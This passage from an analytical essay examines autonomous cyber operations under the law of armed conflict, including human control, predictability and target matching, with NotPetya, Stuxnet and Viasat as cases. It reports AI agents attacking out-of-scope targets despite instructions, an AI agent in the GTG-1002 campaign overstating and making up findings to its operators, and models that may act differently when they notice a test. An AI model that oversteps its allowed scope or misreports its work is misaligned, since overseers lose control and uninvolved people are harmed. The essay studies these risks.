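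Under the activation view, the attack begins only after those years have passed. The specific duties to verify the target and weigh civilian harm then apply all at once, perhaps in a crisis where the commander has an hour to decide, which is too little time to map a power company's dependencies. A real judgement at that point therefore depends on work people did during the wait, which is a strong reason to look at earlier stages as well. An armed force that maintains access for years could be expected to keep its information about civilian users equally current.

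### Where people decided in the GTG-1002 campaign

A 2025 espionage campaign shows in unusual detail where people make decisions when software does most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort.

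People chose the targets. After that, they mainly decided:

- whether to move from reconnaissance to active exploitation;
- whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network;
- which data to take and keep.

Between these points the model worked alone. In one example, the model took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit, get in and explore the internal services. The human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, the model worked in a database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes.

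According to Anthropic's account of the steps, the approvals came late. The model had tested its exploit before anyone approved using it. In the database example, it had created a hidden account for later access and downloaded its results before a person reviewed what to take. The operators also depended on the model's own reports, in which it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work.

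Boulanin and colleagues would count a weapon that waits for approval as remote-controlled only if the person deliberates before approving. Otherwise, it may in effect be autonomous. Two minutes may be enough for a person to consider one exploit against one machine, but not to find out who else depends on everything the software explored in the previous four hours.

All the figures are Anthropic's own, and the company sells the model and recommends it for cyber defence. It based its estimate of the human share on the speed, number and pattern of requests. It could see only what the group did with Claude and would have missed any planning meetings or work with other software, so the true human share may be larger. In the two examples, review takes between about 1 and 14 per cent of the combined time, which suggests that the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent includes other work, such as choosing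 targets.

The campaign was also espionage rather than an attack in the legal sense. Its operators stepped in for decisions that mattered to their mission, and Anthropic describes no review of possible harm to third parties. It is therefore technically possible for people to approve each new stage of a largely automated operation, but this protects civilians only if someone considers the risk to them before each approval.

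### An example: the fuel-logistics server

Suppose two states are at war, and one wants to disable the server through which the other's army orders and distributes fuel.

- **15 January:** A legal adviser approves an autonomous agent for the task. Only the army uses the server.
- **10 March:** Operators enter the network and place the agent on a neighbouring machine, where it waits for a command. They confirm that the server has no civilian users.
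- **4 May:** A civilian hospital loses its usual supplier and begins to order diesel for its emergency generators through the server.
- **12 June, 02:00:** The commander activates the agent, relying on the survey from March.
- **12 June, 02:14:** The agent has chosen a route through three other machines and reaches the server.
- **12 June, 02:20:** It releases the payload. The server stops, and the hospital has diesel for 40 hours.

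In June the server is still a military objective because the army's fuel depends on it, but the expected civilian harm has changed. A careful commander would now consider blocking only the army's orders, waiting until the hospital has another supplier, or going ahead if the military advantage is great enough.

Someone who regards programming as human control can say that the agent did exactly what people told it to do, but nobody gave it an instruction about hospitals, so it could not detect that one was involved. A life-cycle assessment could go either way. The government could point to careful design, thorough tests and a proper approval in January, but if its procedure included a new check before activation, the commander skipped it.

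In the ICRC's view, the commander had to judge the facts as they stood in June. A check was probably feasible, since the agent had been next to the server for three months and might have been able to list its users, a source of information that a pilot above a fuel depot lacks. But checking could have exposed the agent, and that risk counts in deciding what was feasible. If the hospital had ordered through a fuel dealer, the list might have shown only the dealer, and a commander who checked it could have acted lawfully and still cut off the hospital.

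The UN text of September 2026 might not cover the agent. According to the UN transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption how the group understood its description of autonomous weapons. He distinguished between a class of targets, within which the system itself picks out objects, and a specific group of targets that the people responsible have determined. People chose this server in January, so a government could argue that the agent falls outside the description, even though it found its own way through the network and released the payload alone.

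Control over this operation is best judged at 02:00 on 12 June, the last moment when a person could get current facts and still change the outcome. If the agent had stopped at the server and asked for permission, that moment would have come at about 02:20, when the commander could also have seen which machines the agent had passed through. An order between those times to call off the operation would have helped only if it could reach the agent in time.

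If the operators had instead given the agent its own trigger in March, the last such moment would have been 10 March, eight weeks before the hospital arrived. Their information would have been correct that day, but they would have chosen to let the agent act later on facts that nobody was going to check. An investigator should examine that choice. Defenders who authorise automatic responses in advance make a similar one.

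## Predictability of the software and of its effects

Operators who leave a program to act without another check are relying on a prediction. When they call the program predictable, they may mean any of three things:

- it performs as specified, so that an instruction to stop a server does stop the server;
- they can foresee its choices, such as which machines it will enter and in what order;
- they can foresee the consequences in the network, including who else loses a service when the server stops.

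The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws similar distinctions for physical weapons. Reliability is how consistently a weapon works without failing. Predictability in a narrow sense means knowing how the weapon works, and in a broad sense means knowing what will result from using it. An anti-personnel mine can be highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable, because it explodes whenever enough weight presses on it. But nobody knows who will step on it or when, so its consequences are highly unpredictable.

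Operators can predict what a simple program will do and still may not foresee its effects. Suppose they write a twenty-line script that shuts down one named login server at an army base at three in the morning. They run it two hundred times on a copy of the server, and it works every time. Anyone who reads the code can see which machine it will shut down, because the script does not select its target. But some years ago a contractor connected the regional ambulance service to the same server to save money, so the dispatchers on the morning shift cannot log in at six o'clock.

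The script performed as specified and as its developers had foreseen, but its code contained no information about ambulances. Fixed rules are therefore a weaker guarantee than they seem. They make the tool predictable, but the rule of proportionality concerns expected civilian harm, which also depends on the network. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC also counts indirect or "reverberating" harm, however late or far away it occurs, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it.

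### Why effects in networks are hard to foresee

Even the owner of a network often has no complete list of what depends on each machine. Engineers add connections over the years and then leave, and the owner may discover a dependency only when something fails. An attacker usually knows less than the owner, because reconnaissance shows only the traffic that passes at the time. It may miss a payroll program that contacts a server once a month, or a backup system that contacts the server only in an emergency.

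Shared services spread the effects of an attack to people who have nothing to do with the target. Many organisations rent computing power, login systems or communications from the same supplier, so an attack on the supplier's equipment can affect all of them. The damage can be much greater if the software also spreads by itself, as NotPetya did in 2017 when it travelled from Ukraine to companies around the world.

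Targets also change between the survey and the attack. Administrators patch their programs and sometimes rebuild a server. An exploit that worked in March may do nothing in June, or may crash a machine that the operators only meant to pass through.

Victims' reactions add to the uncertainty. A company that discovers an intruder may disconnect systems the intruder never touched, harming its own customers. In war, the enemy may also try to deceive the software or interfere with it, which is one reason the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

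### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The European Union later condemned the attack as a Russian operation. According to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*, the attackers got into the network Viasat used to manage its customers' modems, then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory.

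The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network was technically quite precise. The commands worked, and Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the incident stayed within a single consumer-oriented part of the network and left most users unaffected. Yet only several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, while tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon could no longer remotely monitor or control about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and other parts of central Europe, though the turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode.

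The attack affected the turbines because they relied on the same satellite service. The attackers probably could not have learned from a list of modems what each one was connected to.

The form of the repair was just as hard to foresee. A factory update could restore the modems, but Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors because that was faster, as iTnews reports. This could matter under the *Tallinn Manual* experts' majority test, which depends on whether a repair requires new parts, because the company used new parts that were not strictly necessary.

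The case is limited evidence about autonomy and foresight. Nothing suggests that the software chose its own targets, and the attackers have not said what they expected, so they may have foreseen the spillover and accepted it. Still, forecasting the civilian harm would have required knowing what tens of thousands of private customers in several countries used their modems for.

### What learning and planning add

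The main uncertainty with a fixed script is its effects, but people may also be unable to foresee the choices of software that learns or plans. A program that has learned from examples to recognise military servers may rely on a feature that happened to be common in those examples, and it will then misjudge servers that lack it. An agent that plans may take different routes to the same goal on different runs.

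Such an agent can still be very reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. Someone who had seen these results could predict that the models would succeed again, but not every step they would take.

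Groups of agents are even harder to predict. The ICRC notes that complex swarms may develop collective behaviour that nobody designed and that a commander can predict only in probabilities. It concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful to use anywhere.

That conclusion may be too broad for software, because people can sometimes foresee a program's effects without foreseeing its choices. If an agent is inside a network that contains only military computers, has no outside connection and provides no service to civilians, its route matters little to civilians because every machine it can reach is military. The hard part is establishing that the network is closed and that no civilian relies on it.

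### The arithmetic of repeated choices

An agent that works through many machines also has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it classifies each machine as military or civilian and is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the choices are independent, which means that an error on one machine makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets every machine right is then

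P(all correct) = p^n

where p is the accuracy per machine and n is the number of machines. For 100 machines this gives 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366, or about 37 per cent. The agent will probably make at least one mistake, even though each choice looked safe by itself.

| Accuracy per machine | All correct, 10 machines | All correct, 100 machines | All correct, 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
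| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The agent would need an accuracy of about 99.95 per cent per machine to have a 95 per cent chance of choosing correctly on all 100 machines. Testers would have to see nearly 6,000 correct choices in a row before they could claim that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, and the test machines would have to resemble the real ones.

The independence assumption does not account for the way mistakes cluster. Machines in one network often run the same software and follow the same naming scheme, so a feature that misleads the agent once may mislead it throughout the network. In the extreme case, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of being right about all 100 machines and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about all of them.

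An agent that picks the right machine 99 per cent of the time will make an average of one mistake per 100 machines, whether or not its errors are independent. If they are independent, a flawless operation on 100 machines is unlikely, but the chance of more than five mistakes is below 0.1 per cent. If the agent makes the same error everywhere, a flawless operation is almost certain, but there is a 1 per cent chance of hitting 100 wrong machines. A commander who knows only the 99 per cent figure cannot tell which of these risks the operation carries.

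The formula also treats accuracy as constant, although an enemy who discovers what the agent looks for can lower it by disguising machines. If the agent plans, an early mistake changes which machines the agent encounters later. The count gives every error the same weight, whether the agent has disabled a printer or the computer that runs a dialysis unit.

### Acting outside the permitted scope

An agent may also attack a machine that its instructions do not permit it to target. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

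For armed forces, the main lesson is that a written limit may fail to confine a capable agent. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026), a paper from AISI, reports that clearer wording about what was off limits made such attacks much rarer in simulations but did not end them. AISI also disclosed that in an earlier cyber test, agents with access to the live internet took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of those actions came from another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

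The test's percentages do not show how often a military agent would do the same, because an armed force would use its own instructions, targets and technical barriers. Souly and colleagues say the main limitation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. They also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

Testing a model without safeguards may resemble military use more than commercial use. Safeguards that block cyber attacks would also hinder an offensive operation, so an armed force would presumably remove or replace them. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

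### How legal review tests predictability

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. The ICRC thinks states outside the Protocol have a similar duty, though lawyers dispute this. Only a few states have publicly reviewed cyber capabilities.

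Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland adapted the procedure to autonomous cyber capabilities in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, building on an ICRC guide. Their review has nine steps:

1. Examine the tool's design and performance, including its code, its ability to adapt, its safeguards and how it interacts with operators and its surroundings.
2. Establish its normal or expected use.
3. Decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method of warfare that requires review.
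4. Check whether any rule bans or restricts that specific kind of weapon.
5. Apply the general rules on weapons, such as the ban on those that are indiscriminate by nature.
6. If existing rules do not cover the use, assess it against the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
7. Consider other international law, such as neutrality and human rights.
8. Consider domestic law.
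9. Reach a conclusion and issue the legal advice.

Reviewers can learn from the design whether the tool performs as specified and how predictable its choices are. To apply the ban on indiscriminate weapons, they must then determine whether users could aim the tool and limit its effects in the networks where it would normally be used.

The answer depends heavily on how the reviewers define normal use. A payload written for one model of radar controller has a narrow normal use, but an agent that accepts any goal in ordinary language hardly has one, because each new goal in effect makes it a different tool.

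Some tools may escape legal review because a state can argue that software is not a weapon if nobody designed it for an attack in the legal sense. CCDCOE's page on the case, *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, lists the legal review of cyber weapons among the relevant scenarios. But a state that took the narrow view of "attack" might not review a tool that only interrupts a satellite service.

Approval also goes out of date more quickly for software than for conventional weapons. A state reviews an artillery shell before adopting it and again if a modification alters its function. Developers may update a program every week, and a program that learns can change without an update. If an agent depends on a language model, the model's supplier may also replace it.

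Lawyers cannot repeat the full review for every small change, but an approval is of little use if the tool has since changed. One workable compromise is to approve a fixed version, repeat a set of tests after each update and require a new review if the results fall outside agreed limits. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis includes ongoing monitoring and additional review among sixteen matters to consider when reviewing weapons that involve AI. Repeating tests after each update does not work for software that learns during an operation, because nobody can test the changed version before it acts. Reviewers would have to forbid such learning or confine it to functions that do not affect the choice of target.

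Testing takes place on ranges, which are artificial networks like Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy had no cloud-based login service, no real users and no old equipment, which makes it very different from most organisations' networks. It ran automated protection but had no security staff to respond to an intrusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

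A misconfigured router in the range also let the models reach protected services by a shorter route than the builders had intended. If specialists can overlook a path in a small network that they built themselves, a state is likely to overlook more in an enemy's. The state has to build its test copy of that network from reconnaissance, so the copy will lack any connection it has not discovered. Undiscovered connections are a major cause of spillover. A range can therefore provide good evidence about whether a tool works and some evidence about its choices, but little about how it will affect civilians.

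### The comparison with physical weapons

Defenders of cyber tools can reply that nobody demands certainty from physical weapons. Shells miss, and bombing a power station can unexpectedly stop water pumps in other towns. The ICRC points out that even a loitering weapon that always detects its type of radar may strike one with civilians nearby. The law does not require certainty either, since proportionality concerns only the harm that an attacker can expect.

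Software has some advantages over physical weapons. Wind does not push it off course, and operators can rehearse repeatedly on a copy of the target without expending a weapon. A payload can also check the exact identity of a machine before running, while most missiles cannot identify their targets so precisely.

These are good arguments against demanding perfect foresight, but they don't account for how errors are distributed. Armies have measured how widely a given type of shell scatters, and large misses are rare. A commander can therefore limit direct harm to a village by keeping fire well away from it, without knowing where each shell will land. In a network, an error may do as much harm three countries away as on the next machine, and nobody has comparable measurements of how often that happens.

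Disabling a shared login service resembles bombing a power station, because in both cases the harm spreads to whatever depends on the target. But people who bomb a power station usually know which building they have hit and roughly which region it supplies, while an attacker who disables a login service may not even know which countries its users are in.

States have banned some unpredictable weapons and kept others. Most have banned anti-personnel mines, whose users could not foresee or limit who would be hurt. Armed forces still use radar-hunting weapons, which respond to a type of signal that mostly comes from military equipment. By that precedent, a commander may use a cyber tool without knowing its exact route or result, but should be able to name the worst harm it could plausibly do and explain what would prevent it from doing more.

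## Substitutes for geographic limits

With a physical weapon, what prevents more harm is often a line on a map. When a commander confines a loitering drone to one valley, the line does three jobs:

- It lets the commander find out who could be hurt, because someone can photograph the valley and count the houses.
- It keeps other states out of the attack, provided the valley does not cross a border.
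- It caps the harm. Even if the drone attacks everything its sensors pick up, it cannot destroy much more than the valley contains.

A single geographic limit can serve several purposes because people, borders and buildings all have a position on the ground. A computer also has a physical location, but that location has little to do with who depends on the computer or what can reach it. Operators therefore need substitutes, each of which serves only some of these purposes.

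| Substitute | Who could be hurt? | Are other states kept out? | Is the harm capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address ranges and geolocation | Shows who holds an address, rarely who uses the machine | Roughly, if the location data is right | Caps the number of machines, not the effects on others |
| Network boundaries | Yes, if operators have mapped the network | Only if the whole network lies in one country | Fairly well, as long as nothing crosses the boundary |
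| Software used mainly in one country | Only in general terms, as the software's customers | Poorly, because foreign companies use it too | Hardly, unless the tool stays on machines that run it |
| Target matching | Identifies the machine, not the people who rely on it | Keeps the payload from running there, but not the tool from entering | Caps direct harm only |

### Address ranges and geolocation

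Machines on the internet find one another by numerical addresses. Registries allocate these in blocks to telephone companies, universities and armed forces, and publish who holds each block. Developers can write a list of permitted blocks into a tool so that it does nothing outside those blocks. The ICRC calls this geo-fencing. It works best where an army holds a block and uses it only for its own machines.

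Geolocation estimates a machine's location from its IP address. Commercial databases combine registry records with clues such as how long a signal takes to reach the machine. Even when the country is right, the estimate can mislead, because it often shows where traffic enters the internet rather than where the user is. A bank may route its foreign branches' traffic through its head office. Someone using a private relay service appears to be wherever the relay is.

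Several machines can also share one address. An office router may present a single address for hundreds of computers, and a hosting company may run many customers' websites at one address. *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017), by the American security researchers Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, discusses the possibility that a server distributing propaganda runs in a commercial data centre as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. An attacker might have to break in just to learn who else is using that hardware.

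Address lists work even less well inside an organisation. Most internal networks use the same small set of private addresses, so the address of a fuel server in one network may belong to an X-ray machine in another. A tool that has got inside needs another way to identify which network it is in.

An attack aimed at the correct address can still affect other systems. In a denial-of-service attack, many machines send a target so much traffic that it can no longer respond. Bellovin and his co-authors calculate that 10,000 home computers with modest connections could together send 100 gigabits a second. That could fill some of the links of the target's internet provider and cut off the provider's other customers.

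### Network boundaries

The closest substitute for a geographic limit is a network with few outside connections. Attackers can list the machines inside it, and the software can spread only as far as the connections reach. In 2012 an attacker used Shamoon, a program that erases disks, against the oil company Saudi Aramco. Shamoon spread through shared network drives, so it stayed within the company. It did not affect the oil production machinery, which ran on a separate network.

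But the defender builds and maintains the boundary, and the attacker can only guess how well it will contain an attack. A contractor may regularly carry a laptop across it, or a company may still have a permanent link to a supplier that nobody has used since a merger. Many organisations also segment their networks, dividing them internally so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. A case study by Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) presents segmentation as one of the main protections against the kind of attack that hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017. An attacker who relies on segmentation to limit the damage is depending on the victims' precautions.

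Instead of limiting a tool by geography, developers can build the boundary into the tool, for example by having it stop wherever the target organisation's accounts no longer work. Someone still has to set that boundary correctly. In 2026, several AI laboratories' agents reached real organisations during tests because the boundaries around them depended on settings that had been misconfigured.

### Software used mainly in one country: NotPetya

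A program that people use almost exclusively in one country can fail badly as a substitute for a border, even though it looks convenient. The best evidence is the NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017, which began with such a program.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the NotPetya attack worked. The attackers planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian companies widely used to report their taxes, and used it to release a program that encrypted the data on each computer and demanded a ransom. The demand was a disguise, since the attackers had not arranged to keep track of the decryption keys.

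NotPetya spread from machine to machine without human help. It used EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, and a tool that collected passwords from an infected computer's memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue used, but companies that had patched most of their machines were still vulnerable, because NotPetya could take the passwords for those machines from a single unpatched one.

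Starting the attack through the tax software did not confine it to Ukraine, because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian subsidiaries to the rest of their networks. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and a terminal at India's busiest container port stalled. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems.

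On the day of the NotPetya attack, Fortune (2017) reported that it had also hit the Russian oil producer Rosneft, which switched to a reserve system to keep production going. Fortune (2018) reports that Britain and then the United States attributed the attack to Russia in February 2018, and that Russia denied it, pointing out that Russian computers were among those infected. The infections are weak evidence of Russia's innocence, since a state that releases a program without a working limit on where it spreads can damage its own companies too.

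In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other operations. No court has tested these accusations. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* also reports that staff at Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost patient histories and laboratory records. The computers for cardiology, radiology and surgery were unavailable for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month.

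Estimates of the damage vary widely, mainly because they count different things:

- Prosecutors put the losses of three victims, including Heritage Valley, at nearly $1 billion.
- The security company Cybereason added up the losses that companies had reported by the end of 2017 and reached $1.2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*.
- The figures that Crosignani and colleagues collected for eight large listed companies add up to about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million of this and FedEx $400 million.
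- The same study estimates that those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion. An earlier version had put this at $15 billion, as Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported.
- A widely quoted figure for the damage worldwide is $10 billion.

The revision from $15 billion to $7.3 billion shows how much the estimate of customers' losses depends on method. The study's figures also leave out companies, hospitals and government agencies in Ukraine, where the attack began.

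NotPetya could hurt the customers of infected companies without infecting them, because their suppliers had stopped working. The customers lost about four times as much as the suppliers did. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. Harm from a cyber attack can therefore fade with distance, as a blast does, if distance means the number of business relationships between the victim and the infected company. But this is one finding about mostly large companies in one attack, and no commander could have relied on it beforehand.

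The attackers could have made the program check each machine for M.E.Doc before damaging it. This would have spared most of the computers abroad, but it would not have made the attack lawful in a war. The software's users were ordinary businesses that had to file tax returns, and being in an enemy country does not make a business a military objective.

### Target matching and its arithmetic

Target matching restricts a payload to systems with specified characteristics, such as a model of industrial controller, a combination of installed programs, or a serial number. Bellovin and his co-authors regard a machine-readable serial number as the ideal case, because a tool that finds the right one is almost certainly in the right place.

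Suppose a tool can reach 10 million machines and looks for one marker, a particular program. The program also happens to be present on 1 in 100,000 machines that have nothing to do with the target. The expected number of wrong machines is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

Now the developers add a second marker, which wrongly matches 1 machine in 1,000. If the two markers are independent, the expected number falls to

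100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1

Ten such operations would hit one wrong machine on average. Each operation has about a 9.5 per cent chance of hitting at least one.

Independence here means that machines with the first marker are no more likely than others to have the second, which is often untrue. A contractor who installs pumps for an army depot may install the same pumps, with the same software and naming scheme, at waterworks across the country. If half of the 100 machines that pass the first check also pass the second, the tool will hit 50 wrong machines rather than the 0.1 expected if the markers were independent.

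Testing can't easily settle the matter. To be 95 per cent confident that a marker wrongly matches no more than 1 machine in 100,000, testers would have to try it on about 300,000 unrelated machines and find no false matches. To confirm the combined rate for both markers, they would need about 300 million. The figure of 0.1 therefore depends mostly on assuming that the markers are independent. Intelligence about the target's suppliers could support or undermine that assumption.

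Limiting the number of machines a tool can reach reduces the expected number of errors, as adding a marker does. If a network boundary kept the tool to 10,000 machines, the first marker alone would bring the expected number of errors to 0.1. Using both methods is safer than relying on either, because a contractor's standard installation could put the marker on unintended machines and a forgotten cable could breach the boundary, but neither would defeat both safeguards.

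Strict matching also makes the attacker's tool more likely to fail to recognise its own target. If the tool checks two markers, and each has a 95 per cent chance of still being correct when it arrives, it has about a 90 per cent chance of recognising the target. An administrator who replaces one component may defeat the whole operation. Commanders will therefore be tempted to loosen the description, particularly late in a war, when they need the operation to work and have no time for fresh reconnaissance.

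Software can identify some markers only by estimating whether they match. IBM Research built an experimental program called DeepLocker that uses AI to recognise a chosen target by signs such as a face, a voice or a location. This kind of recognition will sometimes be wrong, whereas a serial number can be checked for an exact match.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows what strict matching can achieve. Its makers wanted to break centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. They could not steer the worm to its target, so it had to spread until it reached one of the computers engineers used to program the plant's controllers.

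The security company Symantec published its analysis of Stuxnet's code in 2010 and 2011. The worm checked whether a computer ran Step 7, the Siemens software for programming industrial controllers. If it did, the worm looked for the arrangement of equipment that its makers had specified. It altered the controllers only where it found that arrangement, and hid the changes from the plant's staff. Elsewhere it copied itself but left the machinery alone.

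Stuxnet's makers restricted how it spread. The earliest known version infected only Step 7 project files. Later versions exploited several software flaws but spread through local networks and removable drives, not across the open internet. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. The earliest known version was set to stop infecting new machines after 4 July 2009, and the later ones after 24 June 2012.

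The worm escaped anyway. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, at internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent were in Iran and roughly 40,000 were elsewhere. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec could count only machines that contacted the worm's control servers. It traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, and concluded that the worm had spread beyond them through organisations they worked with.

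Stuxnet failed by a geographic standard, since it spread to 155 countries, and a drone that strayed into that many would cause an international scandal. Lawyers nevertheless often cite it as an example of restraint because it caused no known physical destruction outside Natanz. Some believe, based on what is publicly known, that its use in an armed conflict would probably have complied with the rules of distinction and proportionality, because it had a specific target, its payload did nothing on other machines, and it had an expiry date.

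Whether that judgement is fair depends partly on what counts as harm. Symantec called the additional infections collateral damage, and the owners of the infected computers had to find and remove the worm. This inconvenience hardly counts on the narrow reading of "attack". Someone responsible for a clean control system in Indonesia might disagree, especially since nobody outside the operation could know at first that the payload would stay dormant.

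The restraint also helped the operation. Bellovin and his co-authors point out that Stuxnet had to keep breaking centrifuges for a long time without anyone noticing, and damage elsewhere would have attracted attention. A state that wanted a quick and obvious effect would have less reason to be careful. Stuxnet also required unusually detailed intelligence about the plant. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months, as well as a copy of the equipment to test on. Few autonomous tools will get that much preparation, so Stuxnet is better evidence that a confined cyber weapon is possible than that armed forces will usually build one.

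### Technical conditions and proposed norms

Bellovin, Landau and Lin set two conditions for a cyber weapon that an attacker can use discriminately. The attacker must be able to direct it at explicitly designated targets, and it must minimize significant harm to everything else.

To meet the first condition, the attacker needs a description that fits only the target, and the weapon has to check its surroundings against that description when it arrives. A payload that leaves the target must do no damage elsewhere, and the way the weapon spreads must not cause disruption. Stuxnet passes this test easily, while the Morris worm of 1988, an early program that spread across the internet, fails.

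The condition about harm to others is harder to meet because it depends on knowing what is connected to the target. When nobody can supervise the weapon, it may have to gather some of this information itself. Bellovin and his co-authors compare this to a camera in a guided bomb that could also detect children. An operator who can still observe the network could watch neighbouring machines for trouble, but could not monitor dependencies they don't know about.

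They support their optimism with four attacks that stayed on target, against Estonia, Georgia, Iran and the film company Sony. For autonomous tools, this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the attacks on Estonia and Georgia flooded chosen addresses with traffic, and people largely picked the machines at Sony by hand. Only Stuxnet, used against Iran, had to confine itself to its target. The cases don't include the 2017 NotPetya attack because a draft of the paper was already circulating in July 2016.

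In CyberSecPolitics' *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), the security specialist Dave Aitel objected that the draft treated tools for spying and tools for attack as one category. The published version defines a cyber weapon by its destructive, damaging or degrading effects, but still lists stealing information among the things a payload may do. The objection has some merit, because a spying tool that lands on the wrong machine does much less harm than a destructive one, but it does not weaken the two conditions.

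Five years later, Aitel helped write similar rules. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021), an article for the American website Lawfare, proposes that states agree on how to conduct cyber operations, since they will not agree to stop them. Under these rules, operators should test tools beforehand, choose targets carefully and keep criminals from using the access they create. A worm should have clear boundaries, a way to stop it, and the ability to examine its environment so that it runs only against valid targets.

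Two espionage campaigns initially reached far beyond their real targets. Russian operators hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software that thousands of organisations installed, but disabled nearly all of these backdoors without using them. Chinese operators who exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, put backdoors on any vulnerable machine they could find and protected them with easily guessed passwords. The Russian operators narrowed their campaign through choices they made after gaining access, and a list of addresses could not have replaced those choices.

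Adams and colleagues also apply the limits to machines a tool uses on the way to its target. Attackers often launch the next step of an intrusion from a device they have already taken over, and Russian state hackers have used medical devices for this when less dangerous equipment would have worked. Matching the final target does not prevent this, so a tool needs a separate rule about which machines it may pass through.

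They claim that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". This is plausible if "smarter" means that the worm checks more facts before it acts. A simple check of this kind would have spared many of NotPetya's victims. The claim is much less plausible if "smarter" means that the worm interprets what it finds and decides for itself which targets are valid, because its users would then be less able to predict what it will hit.

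The proposal has had a mixed reception. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, lists it among several scholarly suggestions but says there is still no commonly accepted framework for calling a cyber attack responsible. Outsiders can partly verify restrictions written into a tool's code, which gives them an advantage over a promise. Symantec found Stuxnet's restrictions by reading a captured copy, and analysts could examine another state's tool in the same way.

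### Is target matching stricter than a map?

Supporters of cyber weapons can argue that target matching is better than a geographic limit. A drone confined to a valley may still strike the wrong truck there, while a payload written for one controller leaves all other machines alone, wherever they are. This is correct as far as the choice of machine goes, because a serial number can distinguish between two otherwise identical machines in the same place, which a geographic limit can't do.

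But matching a machine does not show what depends on it. Bellovin, Landau and Lin give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server. The health ministry may rely on it too, and the serial number would not show that.

Target matching limits the direct effects of a cyber attack, but a comparison by the US National Academies finds that the indirect effects usually matter more. The comparison finds the opposite for physical attacks, so geographic limits have this weakness to a lesser extent. NotPetya's record also suggests that indirect effects matter more in cyber attacks, though its payload was not selective at all.

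Partial damage to a server can disrupt the systems that depend on it more than its destruction would. If a bomb destroys the server, those systems lose their connection, which their designers have probably planned for. If a payload only slows the server or corrupts its data, they may carry on with wrong information. For example, a hospital that receives a false delivery date may wait for its supplies, whereas it would telephone someone if it could not reach the supplier.

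Target matching is the best substitute for aiming, but it cannot replace a survey of the people an attack could affect. Even when a machine matches the target perfectly, the commander does not have enough information to judge proportionality unless operators also find out who uses it.

### Third states, sovereignty and neutrality

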